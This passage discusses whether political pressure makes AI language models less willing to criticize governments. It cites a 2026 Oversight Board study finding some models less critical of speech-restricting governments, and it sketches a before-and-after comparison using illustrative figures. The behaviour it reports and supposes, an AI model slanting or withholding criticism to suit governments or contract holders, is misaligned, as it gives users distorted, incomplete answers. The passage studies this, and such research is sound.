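A direct test would compare many answers from models released before and after the federal turn. The closest published study is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. It tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that some were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. This suggests that political pressure can affect what a model will write, even when its developer is in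 another country. But censorship also reduces the amount of critical text available for training, so a model could learn the pattern without its developer yielding to pressure. The study compares governments, so it doesn't show whether American models became less critical of Trump after 2025.

Researchers could test that by asking old and new models to criticize several presidents. If, for example, the share of answers containing substantial criticism of Trump fell from 70% to 60% at companies with federal contracts and from 70% to 67% at companies without them, the extra seven-point drop would be a rough estimate of the contracts' effect. It would miss any pressure that affected all the companies equally, and the researchers would have to check that criticism of other presidents hadn't fallen just as much. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Meta's older models would be easy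 to include because anyone who downloaded their weights can still run them.
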